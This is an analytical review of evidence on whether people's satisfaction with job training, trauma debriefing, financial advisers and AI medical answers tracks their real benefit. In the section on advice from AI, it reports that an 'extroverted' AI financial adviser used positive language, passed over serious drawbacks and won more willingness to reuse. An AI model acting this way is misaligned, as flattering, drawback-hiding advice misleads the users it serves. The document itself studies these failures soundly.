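| Group | Said the programme helped | Effect on total earnings | 95% confidence interval | Effect on share who had any work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 22 and over | 63% | +$538 | −$205 to +$1,281 | +3 points |
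| Women aged 22 and over | 65% | +$751 | +$288 to +$1,214 | +3 points |
| Men aged 16 to 21 | 67% | −$777 | −$1,685 to +$131 | +1 point |
| Women aged 16 to 21 | 72% | −$45 | −$623 to +$533 | +4 points |

The young men apparently lost money by taking part, yet they were slightly more positive about the programme than the older women, whose earnings had clearly risen. Four groups are too few to establish a pattern, so the researchers also estimated the programme's effect on individuals.

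The researchers estimated each participant's gain in two ways. First, they used the experiment to estimate how the effect varied with people's background, such as their work history, and predicted each participant's gain from that. They then checked whether people with larger predicted gains were more likely to say that the programme had helped. Second, they ranked treated and untreated people by earnings and assumed that each person would have had the same rank in the other group. The difference in earnings between the two groups at each rank was the estimated gain for a participant at that rank.

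The first method showed no consistent relation between participants' gains and their answers for any of eight measures of work and earnings. The second showed a strong positive correlation among older women (0.77), almost none among older men (0.08) and negative correlations among young men (−0.45) and young women (−0.42). The older women's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because their estimated gains were larger at higher earnings. Women who credited the programme whenever they were earning well would have produced the same correlation.

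In all four groups, more than half of the participants with no earnings over the 18 months still said the programme had helped them get a job or perform better in one.

Smith and colleagues then looked at what did predict a positive answer. People who had received expensive services, such as classroom training in a trade, were more likely to give one than people who had only had help searching for a job. So were people who were earning more at the time of the survey, or whose earnings had risen since before the programme. The researchers conclude that participants behave like "lay scientists", judging a programme's effect from easily observed clues, such as how much effort went into it and how things turned out.

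They also consider that participants may have been judging something the earnings data missed, such as the quality of a job or their chances of finding one later. The estimates of individual gains were also imprecise, and if the programme helped everyone by a similar amount, participants would have had little difference to detect. The weak correlations therefore don't prove that people misjudged their gains, but they do show that a manager could not have used the answers to find out whom the training had helped.

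### Debriefing after trauma

Psychological debriefing aims to prevent later illness by having a counsellor take someone through a disturbing event and how they felt about it, usually within days. *Psychological debriefing for road traffic accident victims* (Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs, 2000) reports a three-year follow-up of a trial that randomly assigned people in hospital after road accidents to debriefing or no debriefing. At three years, the debriefed patients had more psychiatric symptoms, more pain and more anxiety about travelling as passengers. Patients who were highly distressed at the start tended to recover if they had not been debriefed and to remain distressed if they had.

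Many patients had dropped out by then, so this trial alone is not conclusive. The Cochrane review, *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002), combined the randomised trials and found that a single session neither prevented the disorder nor reduced distress. One trial of burns patients found the disorder more often among those who had been debriefed, but their burns had been worse to begin with. As with Cambridge-Somerville, the lack of benefit is better established than the harm. The reviewers recommended ending compulsory debriefing.

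Recipients often liked debriefing even when it did not improve their outcomes. In a small trial, Lee, Slade and Lygo (1996) found that women debriefed after an early miscarriage considered the session helpful but adapted no better emotionally than women who had not had one. Small, Lumley and colleagues (2000) tested debriefing by midwives after caesarean and other operative births. Most of the debriefed women rated it as helpful, but six months later the group was no less likely to be depressed than women who had received usual care.

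These women may have been right that talking to a kind midwife comforted them on the day. But the sessions were meant to improve their health months later, and their ratings were a poor guide to whether that happened.

### Comparing now with before

Someone who has been through a programme can remember what life was like before it and can see what life is like now. The easiest answer to "did it help?" is the difference between the two, which has two parts:

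change the person sees = real benefit + change that would have happened anyway

People are wrong to credit or blame the programme for both. The table gives three invented examples, with well-being scored from 0 to 100.

| Programme | Before | Now | Now, without the programme | Change the person sees | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling after an accident | 40 | 65 | 70 | +25 | −5 |
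| Training after losing a job | 40 | 70 | 70 | +30 | 0 |
| Physiotherapy for a worsening disease | 60 | 50 | 40 | −10 | +10 |

The accident victim feels much better and thanks the counsellor, although the counselling slightly slowed the recovery. The trainee credits the course with a recovery that would have happened anyway. The physiotherapy patient may call the treatment useless, even though it halved the decline.

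The first two mistakes are especially likely because people tend to seek help when things are at their worst. Smith and colleagues point out that earnings typically dip shortly before people apply for job training, so comparing earnings before and after makes training look better than it is. Officials made the same mistake in the programme that replaced the Job Training Partnership Act, where they judged local offices partly on how much participants' earnings had risen since before they joined. That measure would show a gain whether or not the training worked.

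Most participants can praise a programme even when it makes them less likely to recover. Suppose 70 of every 100 accident victims would recover within a year on their own, but only 65 do so after counselling. If everyone who recovers credits the counselling, 65% will say it helped. Something similar may have happened in Cambridge and Somerville, where 158 of the 253 untreated boys had no conviction for a serious crime by 1956. A treated man who had stayed out of trouble might sincerely thank his counsellor, even though he could easily have stayed out of trouble without one.

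People can also misremember how things were before. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment by Conway and Ross (1984), who randomly assigned students to a three-week study-skills class or a waiting list. The class did not improve grades. Afterwards the two groups rated their current skills about equally, but students who had taken the class remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. Those on the waiting list did not show this bias. The students who took the class apparently assumed that it must have improved their skills, and adjusted their memories to fit.

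Staff have the same difficulty, since they also see people arrive in trouble and leave in better shape. Michael Ross, one of the two experimenters, later warned of a "conspiracy of ignorance" in which the helper and the person being helped both wrongly believe they have succeeded.

### When people can tell

People can better judge whether something helped them when its effect appears quickly, wears off and can be repeated. Someone who takes off their reading glasses sees the page blur, then sharpen when they put them back on. A person whose heartburn returns whenever they stop taking a tablet, and goes away whenever they restart, has compared life with and without the tablet several times. Doctors sometimes make this comparison more formal by switching a single patient between a treatment and an alternative in random order. The patient's expectations can still affect the result, so researchers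 also use sham controls.

Repeated experience alone isn't enough for participants to tell whether a programme helped them. METR's programmers completed many tasks but never did the same one both with and without AI, and they misjudged its effect on their speed. A boy can't live his childhood both with and without a counsellor, and an accident victim who was debriefed can't see how the next three years would have gone without the debriefing.

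More precise questions may help a little. *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2021) compares three American programmes. The researchers again found essentially no relation between participants' answers and the programme's effects for job training, or for a scheme that gave supported jobs to people such as former prisoners. But they found a modest positive relation for Jobs First, a Connecticut welfare reform that put a time limit on benefits. Its survey asked people whether the limit made them go to work sooner than they otherwise would have. Smith and colleagues suspect this wording made the difference because it named a specific outcome and asked people to consider what would have happened without the limit. The three programmes also served different people in different ways, so this remains a guess.

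They have also proposed asking participants to estimate the percentage chance that they would have a job today if they had not taken part. If the average answer is 50% but 55% of participants are working, the implied effect is five percentage points. Participants who remember applying at a low point may guess too low, which would make the programme look more effective than it was. In a randomised trial, researchers could compare the guesses with the control group's actual employment rate before relying on the question elsewhere.

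## Do satisfied clients of financial advisers get better returns?

Few clients of financial advisers are good at comparing their returns with the market's, and the comparison is harder than it looks. The basic figures are easy to find, because the main result of financial advice is a sum of money that appears on a regular statement, and anyone can look up what the market did. The boys in the Cambridge-Somerville study had no such benchmark for their own results.

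### What good advice should deliver

The main test of an adviser is how the client's return after all charges compares with that of a cheap portfolio of similar risk. Shares tend to earn more than cash over long periods and lose more in bad years, so a high return may only show that the client took more risk. A good adviser also spreads the money widely, avoids unnecessary tax, and talks the client out of selling everything when prices crash.

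Market movements hide most of an adviser's effect on returns from clients. One client may gain 12% in a year when a cheap portfolio of the same risk gains 15%, while another loses 15% in a year when the cheap portfolio loses 16%. The second client is more likely to be annoyed, even though the first got worse service.

Chance also makes the shortfall hard to see. Suppose an adviser's choices leave the client 1.5 percentage points a year behind the cheap portfolio on average, and luck moves each year's gap up or down with a standard deviation of five points. The client will beat the cheap portfolio in about 38% of years, and about one client in six will be ahead after ten years. The average shortfall would take about 44 years to reach twice its standard error, roughly the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

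*Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, a study of advisers in Hong Kong, warns against judging advice by how the recommended products later performed. A sensible investment can do badly, and the right advice depends on the client's age, income, goals and existing savings.

### Poor advice that clients liked

Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, avoided this difficulty by grading the advice directly. In research published in 2012, it examined 64 pieces of retirement advice given to real people who had sought out their own advisers. Using benchmarks developed with 12 outside experts, its analysts judged 3% of the advice good (two pieces), 58% adequate and 39% poor. The poor advice failed the legal test that an adviser must have a reasonable basis for a recommendation.

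According to *When the wicked carried us away in captivity* (2012), a column in the Australian trade publication InvestorDaily, 86% of the clients felt they had received good advice. InvestSMART, an investment website, reports that only 5% rated the advice poor and that 81% trusted it "a lot".

Comparing 86% with 3% exaggerates the clients' mistake, since someone who calls adequate advice good is not far wrong. It is fairer to count the clients who got poor advice and thought it was good. There were at least 16, because 25 clients got poor advice and only nine of all 64 did not call their advice good.

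The sample was small, and the regulator was supporting reforms of the industry at the time, so it had some interest in finding problems. But the faults it found were specific. For example, about 44% of the written advice did not consider how long the client's money would last in retirement. A client who has never made a retirement plan may not notice the omission.

Good advice can also be unwelcome. InvestSMART's *The good, the bad, and the ugly* describes an adviser in the study who told a client that their savings would not cover their retirement, even with the changes he recommended. The client came away less confident about the future but with realistic goals. An adviser who didn't mention the shortfall might well have got a higher rating.

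### Investors who don't know their own returns

Glaser and Weber (2007), in *Why inexperienced investors do not learn*, found that online investors' estimates of their own past returns were almost unrelated to the returns in their trading records. On average, these investors also thought they were better than others. Clients who don't know how their investments have done can't use those results to correct a first impression of their adviser.

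Part of the reason may be the statements that investors receive. Hackethal (2017), in *Ignorant Investors, Unimaginative Regulators*, points out that most statements list the gain or loss on each holding but give no consistent view of the whole portfolio. Investors would have to work out their overall return, allowing for money paid in and taken out, and then find a suitable benchmark.

Investors seem to judge their ability by the gains and losses on investments they have sold, as Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2025) argue in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*. They support this with surveys and transaction records of Dutch investors and with an experiment. Judging this way leads people to overrate their ability if they sell their winners and keep their losers, a common habit that economists call the disposition effect.

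Suppose an investor puts £1,000 into each of ten companies. Five holdings rise to £1,200 each and five fall to £750 each. If she sells the five that rose, she makes a profit on every sale, £1,000 in total. But she has lost £1,250 on the shares she still holds, so overall she is £250 worse off.

Bocconi University's *Memory trap* describes research by Gödker, Jiao and Smeets in which people remembered good investment outcomes too often and bad ones too rarely.

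Clear feedback may not be enough to correct these mistakes. In *Persistence is futile*, Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton ran three experiments in which 1,600 people made sixty choices each between investment funds and saw the results. Participants kept choosing funds that had recently done well, when low fees would have been a better guide. The standard warning that past performance does not guarantee future results did not help most of them.

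These studies mostly concern people who make their own choices. Clients with an adviser may follow their results even less closely, since avoiding that work is one reason to hire one.

### What drives satisfaction

If clients don't know their returns, they must judge advisers largely on other things. InvestmentNews' *How to Increase client satisfaction* reports a survey by the market-research company J.D. Power after the 2008 crash. In the previous 12 months, 85% of investors' portfolios had lost value, and 61% of those had lost more than 30%. The adviser accounted for 30% of satisfaction with the investment firm, up from 22% a year earlier. Convenience came second at 17%, and investment returns third at 15%, down from 24%.

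The article describes the figure for returns as the share of investors who put them first, and the figure for the adviser as a share of overall satisfaction, so the two may not be strictly comparable. Clients had also just seen nearly everyone lose money, and may reasonably have concluded that the losses were weak evidence about their own adviser.

An Australian satisfaction index shows that returns matter more at some times than at others. In June 2008, with markets falling, *Perception of adviser performance mostly positive* (Papandrea, 2008) reported that investors' ratings of their adviser's performance had risen by 7% in six months. The overall index slipped from 74.3% to 73.2%, mainly because people over 60 gave lower marks for technical quality and trust. *Performance drives planner satisfaction* (InvestorDaily, 2010) reported that the index fell by 2.6% in October 2010. Its investment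 performance component dropped by 13.8%, while its trust and reliability component rose by 5%.

Even in 2010, when satisfaction did follow returns, it was probably a poor measure of the quality of the advice. Most of the movement in a typical portfolio comes from the market, so clients who rated their advisers lower after a bad half-year were partly blaming them for something they didn't control.

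The University of Adelaide prepared the index, but Lifeplan, a fund manager, sponsored it and explained the changes in ratings. When ratings of advisers rose in 2008, Lifeplan's spokesman speculated that clients understood the market and recognised that their portfolios were appropriate. When ratings fell in 2010, he said clients were looking for someone to blame. Either explanation may be right, but both leave out the possibility that the advice was poor.

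InvestmentNews, a trade publication, took the American survey as a reason for advisers to present themselves as retirement specialists, since "investments can fall 30% a year". Clients may need retirement advice, but a business that learns that personal attention raises satisfaction more than returns do has a reason to spend its money on personal attention.

Clients may also undervalue help that improves their returns. InvestmentNews' *Morningstar study says advisory clients are stuck on investment performance* (2019) describes a survey of nearly 700 investors, who ranked help with controlling their emotions last of 15 things an adviser might offer. Vanguard, a large fund company, claims that keeping a client to a plan adds at least 1.5 percentage points to returns. But Vanguard works closely with advisers, and its claim assumes that advisers are calmer investors than their clients.

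### What advisers recommend and what it costs

Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar (2010), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, tested what advisers in the Boston area recommend by sending them trained auditors who posed as ordinary customers. The auditors said they wanted to invest retirement savings of about $50,000 or $100,000, and made roughly 280 visits. The researchers randomly gave each auditor one of four starting positions:

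- a portfolio with 30% in an industry that had recently done well, and a wish to find more like it;
- a portfolio with 30% in the auditor's own employer, which is risky because one bankruptcy could take both job and savings;
- cash deposits only;
- a cheap, diversified mix of index funds (which simply copy the market) and bonds.

Advisers were unsupportive of the fourth group's index portfolio and suggested moving to actively managed funds, which charge more because a manager picks the investments. An adviser who put the client's interests first would have encouraged this group to change very little. Advisers broadly supported the auditors who were chasing recent winners. They suggested an actively managed fund in nearly half of all visits and an index fund in 7.5%. When they mentioned fees, they tended to play them down.

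Some of the advice was reasonable. In more than three-quarters of visits, advisers asked about things such as income, occupation and family, and they generally recommended a sensible share of equities. They neither encouraged nor clearly discouraged holding the employer's shares, even though selling them would have served both the client and the adviser. Mullainathan and colleagues suggest that advisers feared losing credibility if they criticised the client's employer. In the 2012 version of their paper, they conclude that advisers often reinforce the biases that earn them money.

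The audit covered first meetings with advisers who mostly worked on commission, and many would not give detailed recommendations until the client had moved the money. It didn't measure returns. *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), by ideas42, a research organisation that worked on the audit, cites an estimate from other research that conflicts of interest cost Americans $17 billion a year and lower returns by about 1%.

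Using Canadian records, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) found in *Retail Financial Advice: Does One Size Fit All?* that the identity of a client's adviser explained the riskiness of the portfolio much better than the client's age, risk tolerance and other characteristics did. An adviser's own investments strongly predicted what the clients held. Clients paid about 2.5% a year, 1.5 percentage points more than for a life-cycle fund, which mixes shares and bonds and becomes more cautious as the investor ages.

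An investment of £100,000 that earns 5% a year before charges grows to about £267,000 in 25 years if charges are 1% a year, but to about £185,000 if they are 2.5%. The client paying 2.5% sees the account grow every year, and no statement shows the £82,000 difference.

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) attributes poor advice to advisers' mistaken beliefs rather than greed. Canadian advisers mostly invested their own money as they advised their clients to. They traded often, chased returns and bought expensive funds, and after charges they trailed the market by about 3% a year, much like their clients. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry.

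This makes satisfaction even less informative, since a client who looks for signs of dishonesty may correctly find none. It also weakens Vanguard's claim, at least for these advisers, because people who chase returns with their own savings are unlikely to be good at stopping clients from doing the same.

### Is trust itself a benefit?

Clients might still be right to feel better off. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) assumes that many people find investing frightening. In its model, trust in a manager makes a given investment feel less risky, so clients take more risk and earn more on average than they would alone. Because clients prefer a manager they trust, managers can charge more than their costs. Clients' returns therefore trail the market after fees, but by their own judgement they are still better off than if they had invested alone.

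On this view, the market's return is the wrong guide to what clients would have earned without an adviser. The invented example below uses the Canadian charges and assumes that cash earns 2% and shares 7% on average.

| What a client does with £100,000 | Average return before charges | Charges | Average yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it in cash | 2% | 0% | £2,000 |
| Has an adviser put 60% in shares | 5% | 2.5% | £2,500 |
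| Buys a life-cycle fund with 60% in shares | 5% | 1% | £4,000 |

Someone too nervous to buy the fund gains £500 a year by using the adviser, while someone who would otherwise have bought it loses £1,500 a year. Both might be equally satisfied. Even the nervous client may not have got a good deal, because a 30% fall in shares would lose them £18,000, a lot of risk for an extra £500 a year.

The answer therefore depends on what clients would do without an adviser. Chalmers and Reuter (2020), in *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?*, studied a retirement plan for university employees in Oregon that stopped offering brokers to new members. The kind of people who would have used brokers then became more likely to choose target-date funds, also called life-cycle funds. The brokers' clients had earned less than portfolios of these funds while taking similar risk. These employees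 apparently didn't need a broker's reassurance to buy shares, but their plan offered a simple alternative. Someone choosing alone among thousands of funds may be more likely to stay in cash.

*Money Doctors* also describes how trust can harm clients, because managers in its model gain by pandering to their mistaken beliefs about which investments will do well. The Boston advisers seemed to do much the same when they responded warmly to auditors who chased returns. Clients often take a long relationship as a sign of good advice, but a relationship can last whether the client's trust helps or harms them.

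### Advice from AI

AI could remove the commission, but clients would still have to judge the advice. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had people play investors with particular preferences, such as steady dividends. Each participant told an AI adviser what they wanted, discussed four companies with it, ranked the companies and rated the adviser. A financial expert had already scored how well each company suited each type of investor, and the researchers used a rank correlation to compare the participant's ranking with the expert's.

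One group of 29 people tried an adviser that used their stated preferences and one that ignored them. A second group of 31 tried two personalised advisers, one instructed to be extroverted and the other to be conscientious.

| Adviser | Agreement with the expert | Satisfaction (out of 7) | Willingness to use it (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 0.11 | 5.35 | 5.31 |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 5.69 | 5.48 |
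| Conscientious | 0.26 | 5.27 | 4.89 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 5.58 | 5.46 |

In the first group, the personalised adviser scored higher for providing information, but on every other question, including whether the adviser understood their needs, the differences could easily have been due to chance. Personalising helped only when the AI had correctly understood what the person wanted. When it had not, agreement with the expert fell below zero (−0.23), so people preferred unsuitable companies.

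In the second group, people were clearly more willing to use the extroverted adviser again. They also trusted it more, though this difference was statistically significant only among those whose preferences both advisers had understood. Satisfaction did not differ significantly. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one sounded more negative and less certain.

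The evidence that the extroverted adviser gave worse advice is weak. Takayanagi and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference between 0.26 and 0.12, and a ranking of four companies is a rough measure. The participants had no money at stake, and the AI was Llama-3.1 8B, a small model much less capable than current ones. The finding that people couldn't tell personalised advice from generic advice is easier to believe, because it fits what ASIC found with human advisers.

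More recent models give better advice by textbook standards. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes a working paper by Taha Choukhmane and colleagues, who asked 1,000 people to write requests for financial advice. The researchers gave these requests to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on behalf of simulated people aged 22 to 90. By following the answers, the simulated people came closer to what economists recommend than real households do. They saved while working and held diversified share funds, with fewer shares after 45. But the models adjusted spending poorly after a loss of income and were weak at rebalancing, which means restoring the intended mix of shares and safer assets after prices move.

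The quality of the advice also depended on who asked. With income and market returns held the same, requests from people with low financial literacy led to nearly $50,000 (about 4%) less wealth at age 60 than requests from people with high literacy. Requests written by women led to nearly $60,000 less than those written by men, mainly because the AI recommended fewer shares. About two-thirds of that gap came from how the requests were worded, and the rest from the AI recommending less risk because the person was a woman. More wealth isn't always better for someone who dislikes risk, but the people who received the weaker advice had no way of knowing that wording their question differently would have changed the answer.

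The simulation assumes that people follow the AI's recommendations. It didn't measure their satisfaction or any real person's returns, so it can't show whether the people who like AI advice most are the ones it helps.

### Making firms check outcomes

Since July 2023, the UK Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has required firms to look beyond client satisfaction and act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The rules cover product design, whether the price is fair for what the customer gets, whether customers understand what they are buying, and the support they receive afterwards. Firms must monitor these outcomes, act on problems, and have their boards review the results at least once a year.

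The British Steel pension transfers of 2017 show why a regulator might not want to wait for complaints. After the pension scheme was restructured, members had to choose between staying in a scheme that paid a guaranteed income for life and taking a lump sum to invest themselves. Nearly 8,000 took the lump sum, usually after seeing a financial adviser. Many advisers were paid only if the client transferred. The regulator judged the advice unsuitable in nearly half of the cases it reviewed. The UK's National Audit Office described the episode in *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022).

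Many of the former members had not complained. A pension transfer can look like a success for years, because the client sees a six-figure sum in their own name but not the guaranteed income they gave up. In late 2022 the regulator therefore ordered firms to review their advice without waiting for complaints, and to compensate clients who had lost out.

Firms calculated the loss by comparing what the client now had with the cost of replacing the guaranteed pension. That cost had fallen sharply as interest rates rose during 2022, and some steelworkers learned that they had received unsuitable advice but were owed nothing.

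## When users and experts disagree about an AI's medical or legal answers, who is right?

The regulator's reviewers knew what suitable pension advice looked like, so they found faults that many steelworkers had not complained about. AI answers to medical and legal questions seem to need expert review too, since a patient can tell whether an answer is clear and kind but may not notice that it misdescribes a drug. Researchers have compared lay people's ratings of AI answers with the judgement of doctors and lawyers. The two groups often agree, but when they don't, the experts' judgement has weaknesses too.

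### Doctors who preferred the chatbot

In the best-known early comparison, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues collected 195 questions that physicians had answered on Reddit and had an early version of ChatGPT answer them too. Clinicians who didn't know who had written the answers preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of their evaluations. They rated the information good or very good in 78.5% of the chatbot's answers and 22.1% of the physicians', and found 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

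This does not show that ChatGPT was a better doctor. The physicians were answering strangers on a forum and wrote 52 words on average, while ChatGPT wrote 211. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* that the clinicians who judged the answers did not check them for factual accuracy and also co-authored the study.

Lay readers reached the same conclusion. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, used 65 of the same questions. Each of 1,454 Americans read one question and one reply, imagining that they were the patient. The researchers randomly varied who wrote the reply and who participants were told wrote it. The table shows average ratings out of five.

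| Actual author | Author named to participants | Empathy | Quality | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Physician | 3.65 | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| ChatGPT | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 3.10 | 2.76 |

Naming a physician as the author raised every rating, but the text mattered much more. The effect of the label is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers dropped participants who misremembered the named author or failed other checks, and the groups told "physician" ended up about twice as large as those told "chatbot". If people who doubted the chatbot label were more likely to be dropped, the groups were no longer strictly comparable.

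Research assistants then coded the replies without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT's replies had more reassurance, clearer structure and more signs of having listened to the patient. The physicians' replies seemed far more rushed (2.42 against 1.11 on a three-point scale). So readers were partly rewarding the appearance of time and care, which benefits a frightened person but is weak evidence that the medical advice is right.

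Other research also finds that AI answers are rated as more empathetic, but is less consistent on other qualities. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies published up to early 2025. It combined four that measured empathy in comparable ways and found that AI answers scored about one standard deviation higher than physicians' answers (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). If both sets of ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen AI answer would seem more empathetic than a randomly chosen physician's about 76% of the time.

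Of two studies that measured satisfaction, one favoured the AI and the other, with over 1,000 multiple sclerosis patients, found no difference. In a Chinese study of questions from autistic patients, evaluators preferred physicians' answers more often than ChatGPT's (46.9% against 34.9%) and found them more useful. None of the ten studies was a randomised trial, and none measured whether patients' health improved.

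### Can lay readers spot a weak answer?

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer each one. Four physicians then judged whether each answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. The researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

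In one experiment, 96 lay people rated a mixture of these answers and the HealthTap doctors' answers without being told the source.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (out of 5) | Completeness and satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and the small differences could have been due to chance. They also said they were about as likely to follow the advice. In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

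The result is worrying, but the "low accuracy" category could include answers that no doctor had called wrong. Yes counted as three points, maybe as two and no as one, and an answer was low accuracy if it scored nine or less out of 12. An answer that one doctor accepted and three were unsure about would therefore qualify. The researchers also did not sort the HealthTap doctors' answers by accuracy, so lay people may have been comparing doubtful AI answers with some doubtful human ones. For example, one doctor's reply to a question about diagnosing a nerve problem mostly repeated the question and told the patient to see a doctor.

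The high-accuracy AI answers also scored higher on average than the low-accuracy ones on all three measures. The gaps are small, and Shekar and colleagues focus on comparisons with the doctors, so this is weak evidence that lay readers could tell better answers from worse.

In a German study by Armbruster and colleagues (2024), described by Richter and colleagues, 64 patients and a panel of physicians rated answers from ChatGPT and human experts to 100 real questions. The physicians marked a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful, but the patients could not identify these and rated them highly. On average, though, the physicians rated ChatGPT's answers as more correct than the human experts' (4.51 against 3.55 out of five), and they found fewer harmful answers among them. By the physicians' standard, patients who generally preferred ChatGPT were therefore right about the average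 answer.

In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, Jankowski, Mourad and colleagues (2026) showed 328 patients in Swiss, American and Lebanese hospitals two unlabelled answers to one of five questions about medical radiation. One answer came from an official website and the other from ChatGPT-3.5. Experts in an earlier study had judged the two sources comparable, but patients were 0.70 points more satisfied with ChatGPT's answers on a seven-point scale and trusted them 0.65 points more.

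One question was whether a mother must stop breastfeeding after a CT scan with iodine contrast. The official answer cited American College of Radiology guidance that continuing is safe for mother and baby, and added that a mother who was still worried could stop for 24 hours. ChatGPT said that mothers are usually advised to stop for a short period. Patients rated ChatGPT's answer higher than the official one for satisfaction (5.9 vs 4.7) and trust (5.3 vs 4.2). They also found it more reassuring, although a mother who followed it might interrupt feeding unnecessarily.

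Jankowski and colleagues did not assess accuracy, and one question can't show how often this happens. Most participants also used paper forms on which ChatGPT's answer to that question always came first. Still, patients could not have judged the conflict between the two answers without knowing the guidance, though they could judge how much explanation they had received. In their comments, 57 remarks called an official answer too superficial, compared with 10 for ChatGPT, and that complaint about the official answers may well have been fair.

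### Why cancer patients trusted the chatbot less

Patients do not always rate AI answers highly. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, gave GPT-4 the patients' side of 4,257 written consultations with Chinese oncologists. In some consultations patients wanted an explanation of symptoms or test results, and in others they wanted help with a treatment decision. Three other oncologists and a panel of 20 cancer patients rated the replies in random order.

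| | Explanations: oncologist | Explanations: GPT-4 | Decisions: oncologist | Decisions: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients found it at least moderately trustworthy | 77.5% | 77.6% | 93.3% | 50.7% |
| Reviewing oncologists found it fully accurate | 95.1% | 92.4% | 98.0% | 96.9% |

It is tempting to conclude that patients noticed the chatbot's weakness at making decisions, but the second row doesn't fit that reading. On treatment decisions, where patients trusted GPT-4 far less, the reviewers found its accuracy only about one percentage point lower than the oncologists'. On explanations the gap was larger, at 2.7 points, and patients saw no difference. (Bai and colleagues report a significant accuracy gap for decisions and none for explanations. Their published counts suggest the reverse: a standard chi-square test gives p-values of about 0.1 for decisions and 0.001 for explanations.)

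The patients were probably not reacting to false statements. They rated GPT-4's replies about decisions as much less complete than the oncologists', while the reviewing oncologists thought nearly all the replies were complete. Returning patients often leave out history that their own doctor already knows, so an oncologist could draw on that history while GPT-4 had only the message. Bai and colleagues describe a breast cancer patient with persistent back pain, which GPT-4 attributed to muscles or joints when a doctor would have considered whether the cancer had spread. They also suggest that patients struggled to find the important point in GPT-4's long replies.

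The two panels also disagreed about empathy. The oncologists rated GPT-4 higher, while the patients rated their doctors higher, especially on treatment decisions. The patients have the better claim to be right here, because an empathetic reply is meant to make the patient feel understood. But the panel had only 20 patients, all volunteers, who made thousands of ratings between them, so the results may reflect the tastes of a few people.

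### How reliable are the experts?

Experts are most useful when they find errors that anyone could then confirm. Krichevsky and colleagues compared ChatGPT-3.5 with the drug information service at Hannover Medical School, using 70 real questions, nearly all from physicians about particular patients. ChatGPT's mistakes included describing tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. A pharmacology textbook would show that these answers are wrong, however satisfied a patient was with them.

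Three doctors, with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience, rated the answers. Each preferred the service's answer at least 97% of the time, but they often disagreed about which answers contained errors.

| Evaluator's experience | ChatGPT answers with a factual error | Service answers with a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| 4 years | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| 23 years | 55.7% | 17.1% |

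Krichevsky and colleagues measured agreement between evaluators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.943 for which answer was better but only 0.486 for whether an answer contained an error. Some of the disagreement came from evaluators counting omissions as errors. The most experienced evaluator found the most errors in both sets of answers, which suggests that less expert evaluators missed some.

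The near-perfect agreement on which answer was better is also weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers had hidden who wrote each answer, but all three evaluators recognised ChatGPT's answers almost every time. Evaluators who favoured their colleagues would have agreed just as strongly. The evaluators also co-wrote the study. Bias can't explain the mistake about insulin, but it could have affected the overall preference and the quality scores.

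Shekar and colleagues found direct signs of this bias. Physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them significantly lower than the doctors' answers for accuracy, strength and completeness. Other physicians who rated the same answers without knowing the source found no significant difference. The two groups were different people, so some of the gap may exist because one group graded more strictly. Physicians from the group that knew the source had also helped sort the AI answers into high and low accuracy, so some of the "low accuracy" answers that lay people supposedly overrated may have been better than their label.

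Even a good reviewer's objections can be mostly wrong when errors are uncommon. Suppose 10 of every 100 answers contain a serious error, and a reviewer catches 70% of them but also wrongly objects to 10% of the sound answers. The reviewer will flag seven bad answers and nine sound ones. If researchers count only the answers that two such reviewers independently flag, about five of every six objections will be correct, but they will miss about half of the errors. Studies should therefore publish the disputed answers as well as an average score, so that others can check them against guidelines.

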